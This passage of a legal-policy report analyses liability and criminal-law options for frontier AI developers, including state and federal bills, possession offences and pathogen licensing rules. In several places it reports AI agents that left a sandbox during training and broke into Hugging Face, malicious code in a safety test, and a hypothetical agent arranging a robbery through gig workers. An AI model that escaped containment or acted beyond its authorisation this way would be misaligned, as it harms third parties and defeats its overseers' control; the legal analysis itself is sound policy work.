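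The chain also includes the makers of models that someone else has distilled, and the bill doesn't require their consent. If Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, as the US science adviser alleges, and K3 caused a catastrophe, victims could argue that Anthropic belonged to K3's chain of development. If American courts couldn't reach Moonshot, Anthropic might have to pay all the damages. A legislature should exclude developers whose outputs others copied without permission, or at least those that took reasonable steps to prevent the copying.

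When a model is stolen, a crime and a period of time separate its training from the injury, which makes the Alaskan explosives case an imperfect precedent. The model bill makes no exception for theft and sets no date after which the developer's responsibility ends. The laboratory that trained the stolen model would therefore be liable if a court accepted that the model had caused the harm. A company that only stored the weights would be exempt, even if its poor security had allowed the theft.

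The bill has a separate rule for open-weight releases. A developer that publishes weights is strictly liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from any use of them, or of any model derived from them, if the harm occurs within five years of the release. The general liability clause has no time limit or foreseeability condition. A court would probably apply the specific rule to published weights, because otherwise the five-year limit would have no effect.

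Strangely, the bill can treat a laboratory more harshly for having its weights stolen than for publishing them. If one laboratory publishes its weights in 2027, another loses equally dangerous weights to a burglary that year, and both models cause a catastrophe in 2034, the first laboratory owes nothing under the bill, while the second may owe billions. A five-year limit for stolen weights, starting when the laboratory reports the theft, would remove this anomaly and encourage prompt reporting.

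The victim's case is strongest when a model acts against its instructions, because there is no criminal between the developer and the injury. The bill also rules out the defence that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. The developer could still blame whoever ran the model. If the malicious code in the UK AI Security Institute's July test had led to a catastrophe, Anthropic would have been liable under the bill, while the Institute, which had left internet access on, would probably have been exempt as a user of the model. That exemption seems too generous, because testers decide what a model can access.

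### Whether training without release is enough

A developer whose unreleased model caused a catastrophe would first argue that the word "and" in the bill makes release a requirement for liability. The bill designates "development, training, and release" as the dangerous activity, and a developer that has released nothing has done only two of the three. One of the legislative findings also refers to people who "designed, trained, and released" a model. Tsalidis's summary applies the rule to companies that "develop and release" the most powerful systems, with the aim of making models safe "before release".

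The victims could answer that "and" may list activities that are each dangerous on their own. A sign that prohibits "smoking, eating and drinking" doesn't permit people to smoke as long as they aren't also eating. But judges disagree about such wording, and in *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024) the Supreme Court split six to three over what "and" meant in a list of conditions for a lighter sentence.

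The rest of the bill mostly supports the victims. The liability clause requires catastrophic harm "caused by a frontier AI model" and does not mention release. The chain of development is defined as "designing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, or releasing", and the "or" means that training alone can bring a developer into it. The bill applies if the harm injures a resident of the state or if someone deployed the model there, so a claim doesn't depend on deployment. The summary also describes the liable companies as those that "train or control" frontier models.

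A court should therefore hold the developer liable for harm before release. But a defendant facing billions of dollars in damages would contest the point, and a state that adopts the bill can easily avoid the dispute by writing "development, training or release" and adding that the developer is liable whether or not it released the model. The state could also correct the liability clause, which, read literally, makes *a* frontier developer liable for harm by *a* frontier model, even a competitor's. The summary refers more sensibly to harm by "its model".

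### Dividing the bill for $2 billion of harm

All the frontier developers in the chain are "jointly and severally" liable, so a victim can collect the full damages from any of them. A developer that pays more than its share can recover the excess from the others through a claim for contribution. The court decides the shares by considering how much each developer contributed to the model's abilities and to the way it was deployed, and how close its actions were to the harm. The bill gives no formula for the shares. The computing power each developer used would be a poor measure, because a firm can remove a model's safeguards with about a millionth of the computation used to train it.

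Suppose developer A pre-trained a model and developer B added dangerous abilities to it. The model causes $2 billion of harm, and a court finds A 60% responsible and B 40%. A's share is $1.2 billion and B's is $800 million, but B has only $100 million.

| Rule | A pays | B pays | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer pays only its own share | $1.2 billion | $100 million | $1.3 billion |
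| Joint and several liability | $1.9 billion | $100 million | $2 billion |

Joint and several liability transfers the $700 million shortfall from the victims to A. In theory A can recover that sum from B, but B doesn't have it.

The rule gives A a good reason to check who receives its weights. Before selling them to B, A could ask for proof of B's assets or insist on approving further training. If A had published the weights, it would have no such control over B. If B had distilled the model secretly, A might not know that B existed. The argument for making A cover the shortfall is therefore strongest when A chose to deal with B.

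The percentages also leave out everyone the bill exempts. If a careless power company had connected the model to the grid against A's advice, A and B would still have to pay the victims in full. The bill provides for contribution only from other developers. It doesn't limit the power company's liability under other law, so A could try to recover part of the money from the company, but its success would depend on each state's contribution rules.

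### The bills before Congress

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than new rules to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt current law covers rogue agents. Several members of Congress have responded with liability proposals. These focus on what a model does once it is running, and none appears to make training the trigger for liability.

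On 7 October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. The headline of her press release, which Targeted News Service carried, says developers would be held accountable for "Harms Caused by Their Agents". *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) explains that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Liability would depend on a harmful action by the agent, so a developer that trained a model but never ran it would not be liable. An agent that broke into a company during reinforcement learning would also have acted, and the final text should state that actions during training count.

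Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have a narrower bill that would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Hawley promoted it at a hearing on 30 September, in opposition to much of his own party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Because the bill names developers separately from operators, it could reach a company that trained an agent someone else was running. Liability would still require a hacking incident, unlike under a criminal ban on creating certain models.

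The Hawley–Murphy bill addresses a gap in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) sees a plausible case of recklessness under that Act when a company disables a model's safeguards and leaves it connected to outside networks. But even the recklessness provision requires *intentional* access, so prosecutors would have to attribute the agent's intention to the company, which had probably meant to keep the agent in a sandbox. If they succeeded, the Act would suit victims such as Hugging Face well, because it lets them recover the cost of responding to an intrusion.

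The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, is the broadest of the proposals. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), which announced the outline on 19 November, emphasised civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. The discussion draft that followed on 2 December would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

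Whether the developer is liable can depend on who must not have intended the action. If only the developer's intent matters, the rule might cover a thief's use of a stolen model to attack a hospital, since the developer never wanted that. If the intent of whoever was running the model matters instead, the developer would escape liability because the thief intended the attack. The rule should cover the break-in at Hugging Face under either interpretation, because nobody at OpenAI told the agents to do it.

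The SAFE AI Act does cover training, but through regulation. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, could also make companies set and observe limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the "inputs to the development of frontier models", which presumably include computing power. A company that exceeded its limit during training could then be penalised even if it had harmed no one, much as it could under the EU's AI Act for failing to report a large training run. Most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months.

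The AI LEAD Act, an older proposal before the U.S. Congress, is closer to ordinary product liability. It has separate sections on the liability of developers and deployers. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the claims against developers include one for unreasonably dangerous defects present "at the time of deployment". This wording would make it hard to sue over a model that caused harm during training, unless a court counted running the model for training as deployment.

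| Proposal | What triggers liability | Who is liable | Stage it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model state bill | Catastrophic harm that a frontier model causes | Frontier developers in the chain | Names training; probably covers harm before release |
| CLAIM Act draft | Harm that a developer's agent causes | Developers | Operation |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Hacking by an AI agent | Operators and developers | Operation |
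| SAFE AI Act draft | A model's unintended action against a third party | Developers | Operation; separate regulatory limits reach training |
| AI LEAD Act | Harm from a defective system, among other claims | Developers and deployers, under separate rules | Mainly deployment |

If an agent wipes someone's server during a training run, the three proposals that focus on operation may be more useful to the victim than the model bill that names training. None of the three appears to require a hundred deaths or $1 billion of damage, so the victim could sue over the one server.

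## Offences of making or possessing dangerous things

The liability proposals before Congress apply once an AI agent has done something harmful, but criminal law often applies earlier. A person can go to prison for keeping unregistered hand grenades even if he never uses one, and a creation-based rule would treat some model weights in much the same way.

### How a possession offence works

Most possession offences have four parts: a description of the forbidden object, a requirement that the accused controlled it, a mental element, and licences or defences. The US National Firearms Act, for instance, covers machine guns, which it defines as weapons that fire more than one shot for each pull of the trigger. It is a crime to possess one that isn't registered to you. Registration works as the licence, and the courts have had to decide what the owner must know to be guilty.

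A person can control an object without holding it. Someone with the key to a locked cabinet possesses the gun inside. A laboratory that keeps its model's weights on rented servers would likewise possess them, because it can run, copy or delete the files. The cloud company could delete them too, but it may be unable to read them and may not know what they are. Dozens of engineers may also have access. A statute should therefore treat the laboratory as the possessor, and should treat an employee as one only if he keeps a private copy.

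Courts have had to adapt the idea of control to computer files. In *R v Porter* (2006), a man had deleted indecent images of children from his computers, but specialists could still recover them. The English Court of Appeal held that he did not possess images that he could no longer retrieve himself. A laboratory's engineers are better able to recover deleted files than Porter was, so a law on model weights should define deletion and require the laboratory to destroy its backups.

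The US Constitution bars Congress from punishing people for acts that were lawful when they did them, so a new ban on training could not cover training runs finished before the law took effect. A ban on possession could cover the weights from those runs if the developer kept them after that date, because possession continues from day to day.

### Grenades, rifles and what the owner knew

In *United States v. Freed* (1971), prosecutors charged the defendants with possessing unregistered hand grenades. The indictment did not allege that they knew the grenades were unregistered, and the trial judge dismissed it. The Supreme Court reinstated the charge. Justice William O. Douglas reasoned that hardly anyone would be surprised to learn that having hand grenades is not an innocent act. But the prosecution still had to show that the defendants knew they had grenades, as Justice William Brennan explained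 in a separate opinion.

*Staples v. United States* (1994) arose under the same statute. Federal agents found an AR-15 rifle in Harold Staples's home. The civilian AR-15 fires one shot for each pull of the trigger. Someone had filed down a metal part of this one and fitted components from a military M-16, so that it could fire automatically. Staples said that it had never done so while he owned it and that he hadn't known it could. The trial judge told the jury that it didn't matter whether he knew. The jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to five years' probation and a $5,000 fine.

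The Supreme Court overturned the conviction. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that Americans have a long tradition of owning guns lawfully, so owning a rifle doesn't alert a person to likely regulation the way owning a grenade does. The ten-year maximum sentence also made it unlikely that Congress had meant to convict people who did not know what their weapon could do. The prosecution therefore had to prove that Staples knew his rifle could fire automatically. The Court was interpreting a statute with no explicit knowledge requirement, and it left open the possibility that Congress could write a stricter one.

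English courts have interpreted a similar law more strictly. In *R v Deyemi and Edwards* (2007), two men had an electric stun gun and said they thought it was a torch. The Court of Appeal held that their belief was no defence.

| What must the accused have known? | *Freed* | *Staples* | *Deyemi* |
|---|---|---|---|
| That they had the object | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The features that brought it under the law | Yes | Yes | No |
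| That it was unregistered or forbidden | No | No | No |

In all three cases, a court could convict only someone who knew the object was there, though lawyers sometimes describe them as cases about strict liability.

Suppose a laboratory has trained a model that can break into hospital networks without help, and the law forbids such models. The laboratory knows that it has the weights, but nobody there knows about the ability. Under the English approach the laboratory is already guilty, but under *Staples* it isn't guilty until it learns what the model can do. *Freed* suggests that, once it learns this, ignorance of the law would not be a defence.

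If Congress passed a ban that didn't mention knowledge, an American court would probably follow *Staples*, because companies and universities train models lawfully every day and nothing about a file of weights reveals that the model can shut down a hospital. A prosecutor could reply that frontier developers know their work is risky, as drug and food companies do, and that courts have long accepted strict offences in those industries. But the penalties in those cases were often small. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who was fined $250 over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. A strict offence would be much easier to defend if it carried a modest fine rather than 20 years in prison.

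Knowledge is also harder to prove for a model than for a rifle. Thomas pointed out that an owner who fires an automatic weapon will immediately notice what it does, but a developer can run a model for months without finding an ability that appears only with the right scaffolding. Prosecutors could overcome some claims of ignorance by proving wilful blindness. The Supreme Court defined this in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed the idea from criminal law, as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. A developer that had watched its last model become good at hacking and then forbade its staff to test the next one might well be wilfully blind, but one that ran a weak test in good faith would not be.

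The law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. If a tester logged the break-in but no director read the log, the company might still know enough to be guilty, although the directors personally would not.

### Software made for crime

Germany has criminalised making hacking tools since 2007. Section 202c of its Criminal Code punishes anyone who prepares to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining, selling or passing on a computer program whose purpose is to commit such a crime. The maximum sentence was originally one year and is now two. The section doesn't forbid possession itself, although most people who have such a program will have made or obtained it.

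Security professionals were alarmed because they use the same tools as criminals. An attacker can scan a network for open connections to find a way in, and a company can use the same program to find and close them. Several people, including the head of a security firm and a university lecturer, complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. In May 2009 the Court declined to hear their complaints because it read section 202c as posing no threat to their work.

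The Court held that the offence covers a program only if someone developed or altered it intending it to be used to commit these offences, and only if that intention is outwardly visible, for instance in the program's design or in how the maker advertises it. A program that is merely suitable for crime, even especially suitable, is not covered, so dual-use tools fall outside the offence. The complainants also handled malware that did have a criminal purpose, but they were not preparing a crime because they used it to test systems with the owners' consent.

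Hardly any frontier model would meet this test. Kimi K3.1 Pro is extremely suitable for crime, but Moonshot had tried to reduce its hacking ability, not advertise it. OpenAI had no plan to attack anybody with the research prototype that broke into Hugging Face. Section 202c would cover a small, mediocre model that a criminal sold as a tool for writing malware, but would exclude much more capable models.

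Britain has enacted a broader offence for AI tools that generate images of child sexual abuse. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for creating such images or for "facilitating" their creation. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information or a service, so a file of weights qualifies. The maximum sentence is five years.

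The mental element differs between making and possessing. Section 72 doesn't expressly require a maker to know or intend anything, but "for use for creating" implies a purpose, and it would be odd to convict someone for building an ordinary image generator for advertisers. For possession, prosecutors don't have to prove that the accused knew what the file was, but he has a defence if he proves that he neither knew nor had cause to suspect it. Someone who receives a generator without asking for it also has a defence if he proves that he didn't keep it for an unreasonable time.

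That puts at least part of the burden of proof on the accused. English courts sometimes reduce this burden. In *R v Lambert* (2001), a drugs case, the House of Lords indicated that courts could read similar words as requiring the accused only to raise some evidence of the defence, which the prosecution must then disprove. Nobody yet knows whether judges would read this provision the same way.

The Act also has defences for preventing or investigating crime, and for the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the online safety regulator. A hosting company isn't guilty of storing a user's generator if it didn't know what the file was and removed it promptly on finding out. A director who consents to a company's offence, or connives in it, is also guilty.

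According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, the offence will apply in Scotland as well as in England and Wales. It did not take effect at Royal Assent, and in late July 2026 the official legislation website still listed it as not in force.

A generator built to make child sexual abuse images is much easier to define than a general-purpose model with a dangerous ability. The images are illegal, so the tool's intended output is a crime whoever uses it. People who adapt a model for this purpose usually have to collect abusive images and fine-tune the model on them, which leaves evidence of their intent. Society would also lose almost nothing from a ban, since the tool has no legitimate users.

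None of this is true of a coding model that turns out to be very good at hacking. Its output is legal when a hospital uses it to test its own network but illegal when a blackmailer uses it to attack the same machines. Its training data may consist almost entirely of ordinary software. An ordinary image generator raises the same difficulty, because some users will find prompts that make it produce abusive images despite the developer's efforts to prevent it. The section 72 offence depends on what the tool is for, so it probably wouldn't cover such a generator until somebody adapted it to make those images.

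The German and British laws therefore work because they leave out most general-purpose models. To cover those models, a legislature would have to drop the requirement of a criminal purpose and find another way to separate guilty developers from innocent ones.

### Tennessee's bill on training chatbots

In December 2025 Becky Massey, a Tennessee state senator, introduced *Senate Bill 1493* (2026), which would have made it an offence to "knowingly train" an AI to do any of eight things. Some are alarming, such as encouraging suicide or homicide, or persuading a user to withdraw from family and friends. Others are ordinary features of popular chatbots, including giving emotional support, acting as a companion and simulating a human being "in appearance, voice, or other mannerisms".

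The offence was a Class A felony, which in Tennessee carries 15 to 60 years in prison. Second-degree murder is in the same class. An "aggrieved" person could also have sued for either actual damages or $150,000 without proving any loss, plus punitive damages. A court could have ordered the developer to retrain the AI, or to shut it down until the problem was fixed.

A company that trained a companion chatbot would have committed the felony once the training was done, even if it never released the chatbot and so had no users to sue it. The bill also defined training to include developing a large language model if the developer knew that the model would be used to teach the AI. A firm that supplied a base model, knowing that a start-up planned to turn it into a companion, could therefore have been guilty along with the start-up.

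The law would have applied only to conduct from 1 July 2026. Because it would have punished training a model rather than keeping or running one, a company could have kept selling a companion it had finished training before then.

How much the word "knowingly" would have protected developers depends on the feature being trained. Under Tennessee law, people knowingly cause a result if they are aware that their conduct is reasonably certain to cause it. A developer that rewards its model for warm, sympathetic answers knows that it is training the model to give emotional support. No major developer trains its chatbot to encourage suicide, but some know from lawsuits that their chatbots have allegedly done so. It is doubtful that such a company "knowingly trains" the next version to do it. A prosecutor would have to show that the company was aware that this result was reasonably certain, and a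 company that had tried to fix the problem could say that it expected the fix to work.

National Law Review criticised the bill for turning routine design features into serious felonies, and that criticism seems right. A drafting flaw made the bill even broader. It excluded customer service bots and video game characters from its definition of a "chatbot", but the offence concerned "artificial intelligence", which the bill defined far more widely. Read literally, the bill could have made it a felony for a studio to train a game character to talk like a person.

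The legislature abandoned the offence. LegiList's *SB 1493* records that on 23 April 2026 the Senate replaced it with an advisory council on AI. The House replaced the council with a study the same day, and the Senate agreed. FastDemocracy's *SB 1493* gives 22 May as the date the study bill became law. The state's Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations (TACIR) must report by 31 January 2027.

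TACIR's *Research Plan* (2026) says only one of that year's chatbot bills became law without turning into a study. That law prohibits a chatbot from presenting itself to the public as a qualified mental health professional. The ban resembles one of the eight items on Massey's list, but it applies to what the public sees, not to training.

### The federal bill to ban superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the Sanders and Casar bill, is far more ambitious. It aims to stop companies from building machines that humans cannot control, according to the announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the ban would cover systems that outperform people, as well as any that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Sanders and Casar had earlier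 given overthrowing or undermining the US government as an example of disempowerment.

The bill as introduced is broader than their early summary suggested. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), it would forbid people to develop, possess, fund or deploy a covered system, and would count a company's purely internal use as deployment. It would also cover any system with even one "precursor" characteristic, a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six listed characteristics include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to get round restrictions to hack into computers.

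Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that this would outlaw models that companies already use. It quotes the sponsors' own press release, which says that today's models can hack into computers in this way and can automate research to build smarter AI. The objection is hard to answer on the second trait, which OpenAI's agents showed when they left their sandbox in July. Sanders and Casar might reply that they mean to pause advanced development anyway, but a ban on possession goes further than a pause because it could make it a crime to keep existing models.

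The early summary left open whether the offence would be strict. The bill's criminal penalties require a mental element, either recklessness or intent. In American law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A developer that was unaware its model might have a precursor trait would therefore not be guilty, but one that had seen the trait emerging in earlier models would have a much weaker defence. In November, for example, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. After that estimate, Anthropic would find it hard to claim it was unaware of the risk of "greatly accelerating" AI research.

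Recklessness is a sensible standard, but the phrase "could lead to" is still too broad, because almost any improvement in reasoning could eventually lead to superintelligence. American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids, and a list of six traits gives better notice than the general phrase. The bill would be less likely to be struck down if the six traits were the whole definition and each came with a test.

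The bill hasn't become law, and Cappelletti writes that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since spoken of a "skinny" bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, and thinks some Republicans might support it. The existing bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it, according to Reason. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that a British bill would also ban superintelligence.

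| Law or bill | Forbidden act | Mental element | Longest sentence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Firearms Act | Possessing an unregistered grenade or machine gun | Knowing what the weapon is | 10 years | In force |
| German section 202c | Making, obtaining or supplying a program meant for hacking | Preparing a hacking offence | 2 years | In force |
| UK image-generator offence | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying a generator | Implied purpose for making; for possession, the accused must prove ignorance | 5 years | Enacted, but not in force in late July 2026 |
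| Tennessee bill, as introduced | Training an AI to do any of eight things | Knowledge | 60 years | Replaced by a study |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying a covered system | At least recklessness | 20 years | Not law |

Even the two bills that cover training or creation require a mental element, so neither would impose strict criminal liability. The British possession offence comes closest to doing so.

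Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, proposes strict-liability offences for AI developers, covering harm to the public and systemic risks. He is concerned about agents that commit crimes no human intended. For example, an agent given a lawful goal by its user might hire gig workers online who each unknowingly carry out one part of a robbery. The agent can't have criminal intent in law, the workers didn't know about the robbery, and the developer couldn't have predicted it. Strict liability would ensure that somebody answered for the crime. But if the developer really couldn't have predicted the robbery, sending its staff to prison seems unfair. A fine or an order to pay the victims would be easier to justify. An offence based on systemic risk might not require a victim at all, which makes the question of fairness more pressing.

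### Punishing people for what may happen later

The legal scholar Markus Dubber made the best-known attack on possession offences in *Policing Possession* (2001). He argued that these offences had become an easy way for the state to lock up people it considered dangerous without proving that they had hurt anyone or tried to. By his count, one in five prison and jail sentences that New York courts imposed in 1998 was for possession. Owning a gun is at least one step further from robbery than attempting a robbery is, because the owner may never attempt anything.

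Dubber also objected to the shortcuts that make possession easy to prove. The Supreme Court upheld one such shortcut, by five votes to four, in *County Court of Ulster County v. Allen* (1979). Police had stopped a car in New York that held three men and a 16-year-old girl, and had seen two large handguns in the girl's open handbag. State law let the jury presume that everyone in the car possessed the guns, and the jury convicted all four.

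Andrew Ashworth developed a related criticism in *The Unfairness of Risk-Based Possession Offences* (2011), and again with Lucia Zedner in *Preventive Justice* (2014). A person who owns a dangerous thing can still decide not to misuse it, and convicting him now treats him as if he had already decided to misuse it. Punishing him for what somebody else may decide to do is even harder to justify. Ashworth and Zedner would allow it only if he is sufficiently involved in the other person's wrong, for instance by encouraging or assisting it, or if he has a duty to prevent a harm he can foresee. They would also keep the burden of proof on the prosecution and are wary of strict liability for serious crimes.

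The usual reply is that some objects are too dangerous for the police to wait until someone uses them. If a man keeps a nuclear bomb in his basement, it would be absurd to respect his freedom to decide against using it, since one bad decision would kill everyone in the city and nobody would be left to punish him. Governments reason similarly about dangerous biological agents. Ashworth and Zedner accept that a state has a duty to prevent serious harm, so they mainly dispute which objects qualify and how much the accused must have known.

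Part of their objection is weaker for AI, because it assumes that a free human choice comes between the object and the harm. That is true when a criminal steals a model and misuses it. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anybody choosing it. A model that might do such things on its own is more like a crate of unstable dynamite, which endangers the neighbours even if its owner means no harm.

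An example helps show how much the law should demand of a careful developer. Suppose a laboratory finishes training a general-purpose model on 1 March. On 1 April its tests show that the model can shut down hospital networks without help. The next day the laboratory tells the government, moves one copy of the weights to a machine with no network connection, and deletes all other copies.

Under a strict offence of creating such a model, the laboratory has been guilty since the ability emerged, probably before 1 March. Under an offence of knowingly possessing such a model, the laboratory becomes guilty on 1 April, and its own honest report is the best evidence against it. Under section 202c, the laboratory has committed no crime, because it never intended the model to be used for hacking.

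Section 202c of the German Criminal Code adopts a rule from counterfeiting law that can exempt even people who intended a crime. They escape punishment if they voluntarily give up the plan, avert any danger they have created that others will carry it out, and destroy the tools or report them to the authorities. They could therefore fare better than a well-meaning laboratory would under strict liability for creating a model. Any offence of creating or keeping weights should have a similar exemption for prompt reporting.

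American law has already dealt with part of the reporting problem. An earlier version of the National Firearms Act in effect required people to register weapons that they possessed illegally, and in *Haynes v. United States* (1968) the Supreme Court held that this violated the right against self-incrimination. Congress then changed the law so that prosecutors could not use the registration against the person who filed it for earlier or simultaneous offences, and the Court upheld the new version in *Freed*. Companies don't have this right, though their employees do, but a law that required a laboratory to report a forbidden model could give the same protection to the laboratory and its employees.

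By Ashworth and Zedner's standard, the laboratory shouldn't be criminally liable. It hasn't encouraged or assisted anyone's attack, and it has carried out its duty to guard against foreseeable theft.

The argument from danger still has some force while the weights exist. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 2% chance each year that a spy will steal them despite the precautions, and a 10% chance that the thief will then cause 500 deaths. The expected toll is 0.02 × 0.1 × 500, or one death a year. Deleting the weights removes that risk. A risk of roughly this size would justify an order to delete the model or hand it over, and a criminal penalty if the laboratory knowingly disobeyed.

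A penalty for what the laboratory did before 1 April is harder to justify. Punishment might deter other laboratories from training such models, but only if they can tell beforehand which runs will produce one. An offence of recklessness already covers laboratories that can tell. A strict offence can deter the rest only by making them risk a prison sentence on every large training run.

A licence would serve that purpose more fairly. If the law required one for every training run above a stated size, a laboratory would know before it started whether it could legally proceed. Training without a licence could then be an offence even if the laboratory wrongly believed it had one. *Freed* supports that kind of strictness, because someone who knows he has grenades can reasonably be expected to check whether they are registered.

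## Rules on possessing and creating dangerous pathogens

American law already requires a laboratory to get the government's permission to keep the most dangerous germs, such as the Ebola virus or the plague bacterium, and separate permission for certain experiments that could make a germ harder to control. Some of these rules apply before the dangerous organism exists, which makes them the closest thing in current law to a rule about creating model weights.

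### How a laboratory gets permission

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lists the germs and toxins that most threaten people, and the Department of Agriculture lists those that threaten animals and crops. Officials call them "select agents and toxins". When deciding what to list, HHS must consider how badly an agent harms people, how easily it spreads and whether treatments exist. It must review its list at least every two years.

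The Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* (2017) requires a university that wants to study plague to register first with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the two departments run together. The application names the bacterium, the rooms and the planned work. The university puts one employee, the Responsible Official, in charge of following the rules. A registration lasts at most three years. Roughly 230 organisations held one in the early 2020s.

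The FBI then checks whether anyone who will have access is a "restricted person" under the U.S. Code. The category includes fugitives, unlawful drug users, people dishonourably discharged from the military and anyone convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. Plague also belongs to "Tier 1", the most dangerous group. NCABR (2015), a research association in North Carolina, explains that a laboratory with a Tier 1 agent must assess its staff's suitability before and during their access and put at least three security barriers in front of the room.

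The university also needs a security plan. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the plan must forbid staff from sharing keycards or passwords and require them to report a missing sample, a suspicious visitor or any sign that somebody has altered the inventory. Government inspectors may arrive unannounced. The university can send plague to another laboratory only if both are registered and the programme has approved the transfer. If a vial disappears, the university must tell the government at once, and it must do so even if it later finds the vial.

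Most of this would suit model weights fairly well. A frontier developer could register, vet the engineers who have access, accept inspections and report thefts. But these steps control who holds a dangerous thing after someone has made or collected it, not whether anyone may make it.

### The crimes behind the licences

Three sections of the federal criminal code support the system, and every offence in them has a mental element. The table leaves out fines.

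| Offence | Mental element | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Developing, producing or possessing an agent for use as a weapon (section 175(a)) | Knowledge, and a weapon purpose | Any term up to life |
| Possessing a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies (175(b)) | Knowledge | Up to 10 years |
| Possession of a select agent by a restricted person (175b(a)) | Knowledge | Up to 10 years |
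| Possessing a select agent without registration (175b(c)) | Knowledge | Up to 5 years |
| Transferring a select agent to an unregistered person (175b(b)) | Knowledge, or reasonable cause to believe, that the recipient is unregistered | Up to 5 years |
| Producing, engineering or possessing smallpox virus (175c) | Knowledge | 25 years to life |

Guilt under section 175 depends on what the agent is for, so a terrorist is guilty of possessing the same bacterium that a vaccine company may lawfully hold. The U.S. Code (2013) treats possession for anything other than protective, research or other peaceful purposes as possession "for use as a weapon", so prosecutors don't have to find a bomb. The lesser offence in 175(b) has a more objective test, which is whether a peaceful purpose reasonably justifies the amount held. A man who knows he has a litre of anthrax culture could therefore be guilty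 even if he sincerely thinks he has a good reason for it.

Purpose is irrelevant under section 175b. A scientist who knowingly keeps plague without registering commits a crime even if she is trying to cure it. This offence makes the licence compulsory, and it works much like the ban on unregistered grenades in *Freed*. The transfer offence has the weakest mental element in the table. Someone who had good reason to suspect that a buyer was unregistered can be guilty without knowing it, which is close to a negligence standard.

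Section 175c has no general research exemption and allows only work done by HHS or under its authority. Congress stated in the U.S. Code that private people and companies have no legitimate reason to make or hold the smallpox virus without explicit government authorisation. Yet it still required proof that the defendant acted knowingly, for an offence with a minimum sentence of 25 years. This weakens the case for imprisoning developers without proof of knowledge, since a model that writes software has far more legitimate uses than the smallpox virus does.

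### Permission before creation

The pathogen rule most like a rule triggered by creating model weights is *Restricted experiments*, in the Code of Federal Regulations. It prohibits anyone from carrying out three kinds of experiment, or possessing the products, without approval from the HHS Secretary.

The first kind gives a select agent resistance to a drug, if the agent isn't known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make the disease harder to control. A laboratory with permission to study plague therefore needs further permission to make plague that antibiotics can't treat.

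The second kind of experiment makes DNA containing genes for toxins that kill half of the test animals at a dose below 100 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight. For a 70-kilogram person as sensitive as the animals, that would be less than 7 millionths of a gram. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Restricted Experiments Guidance*, only the genes for botulinum neurotoxin currently qualify.

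The third kind creates hybrids of the viruses behind SARS and COVID-19 by deliberately putting virulence genes from one into the other. When HHS added it in November 2021, it restricted the creation of these hybrids even though the COVID-19 virus wasn't a select agent and laboratories all over the world were already studying it.

An applicant must send a written request with supporting scientific information. HHS must grant or refuse it in writing, and can withdraw its approval later. The rule also covers the products of these experiments, so a scientist can't avoid it by taking over a resistant strain that a colleague made without permission.

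HHS has widened the rule. The 2006 version in the Code of Federal Regulations covered drug resistance only if scientists transferred it with recombinant DNA, a technique for joining genetic material from different sources. The current rule applies to the deliberate "transfer of, or selection for" a resistance trait, so it also covers producing resistance by growing bacteria in the presence of an antibiotic and keeping the survivors.

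Reinforcement learning is also a kind of selection, so the comparison with training is quite close. But the rule covers only "deliberate" selection, so a laboratory whose plague bacteria became resistant by accident has not carried out a restricted experiment. By the same standard, Moonshot would not have needed permission to train Kimi K3, because it hadn't set out to teach the model to hack.

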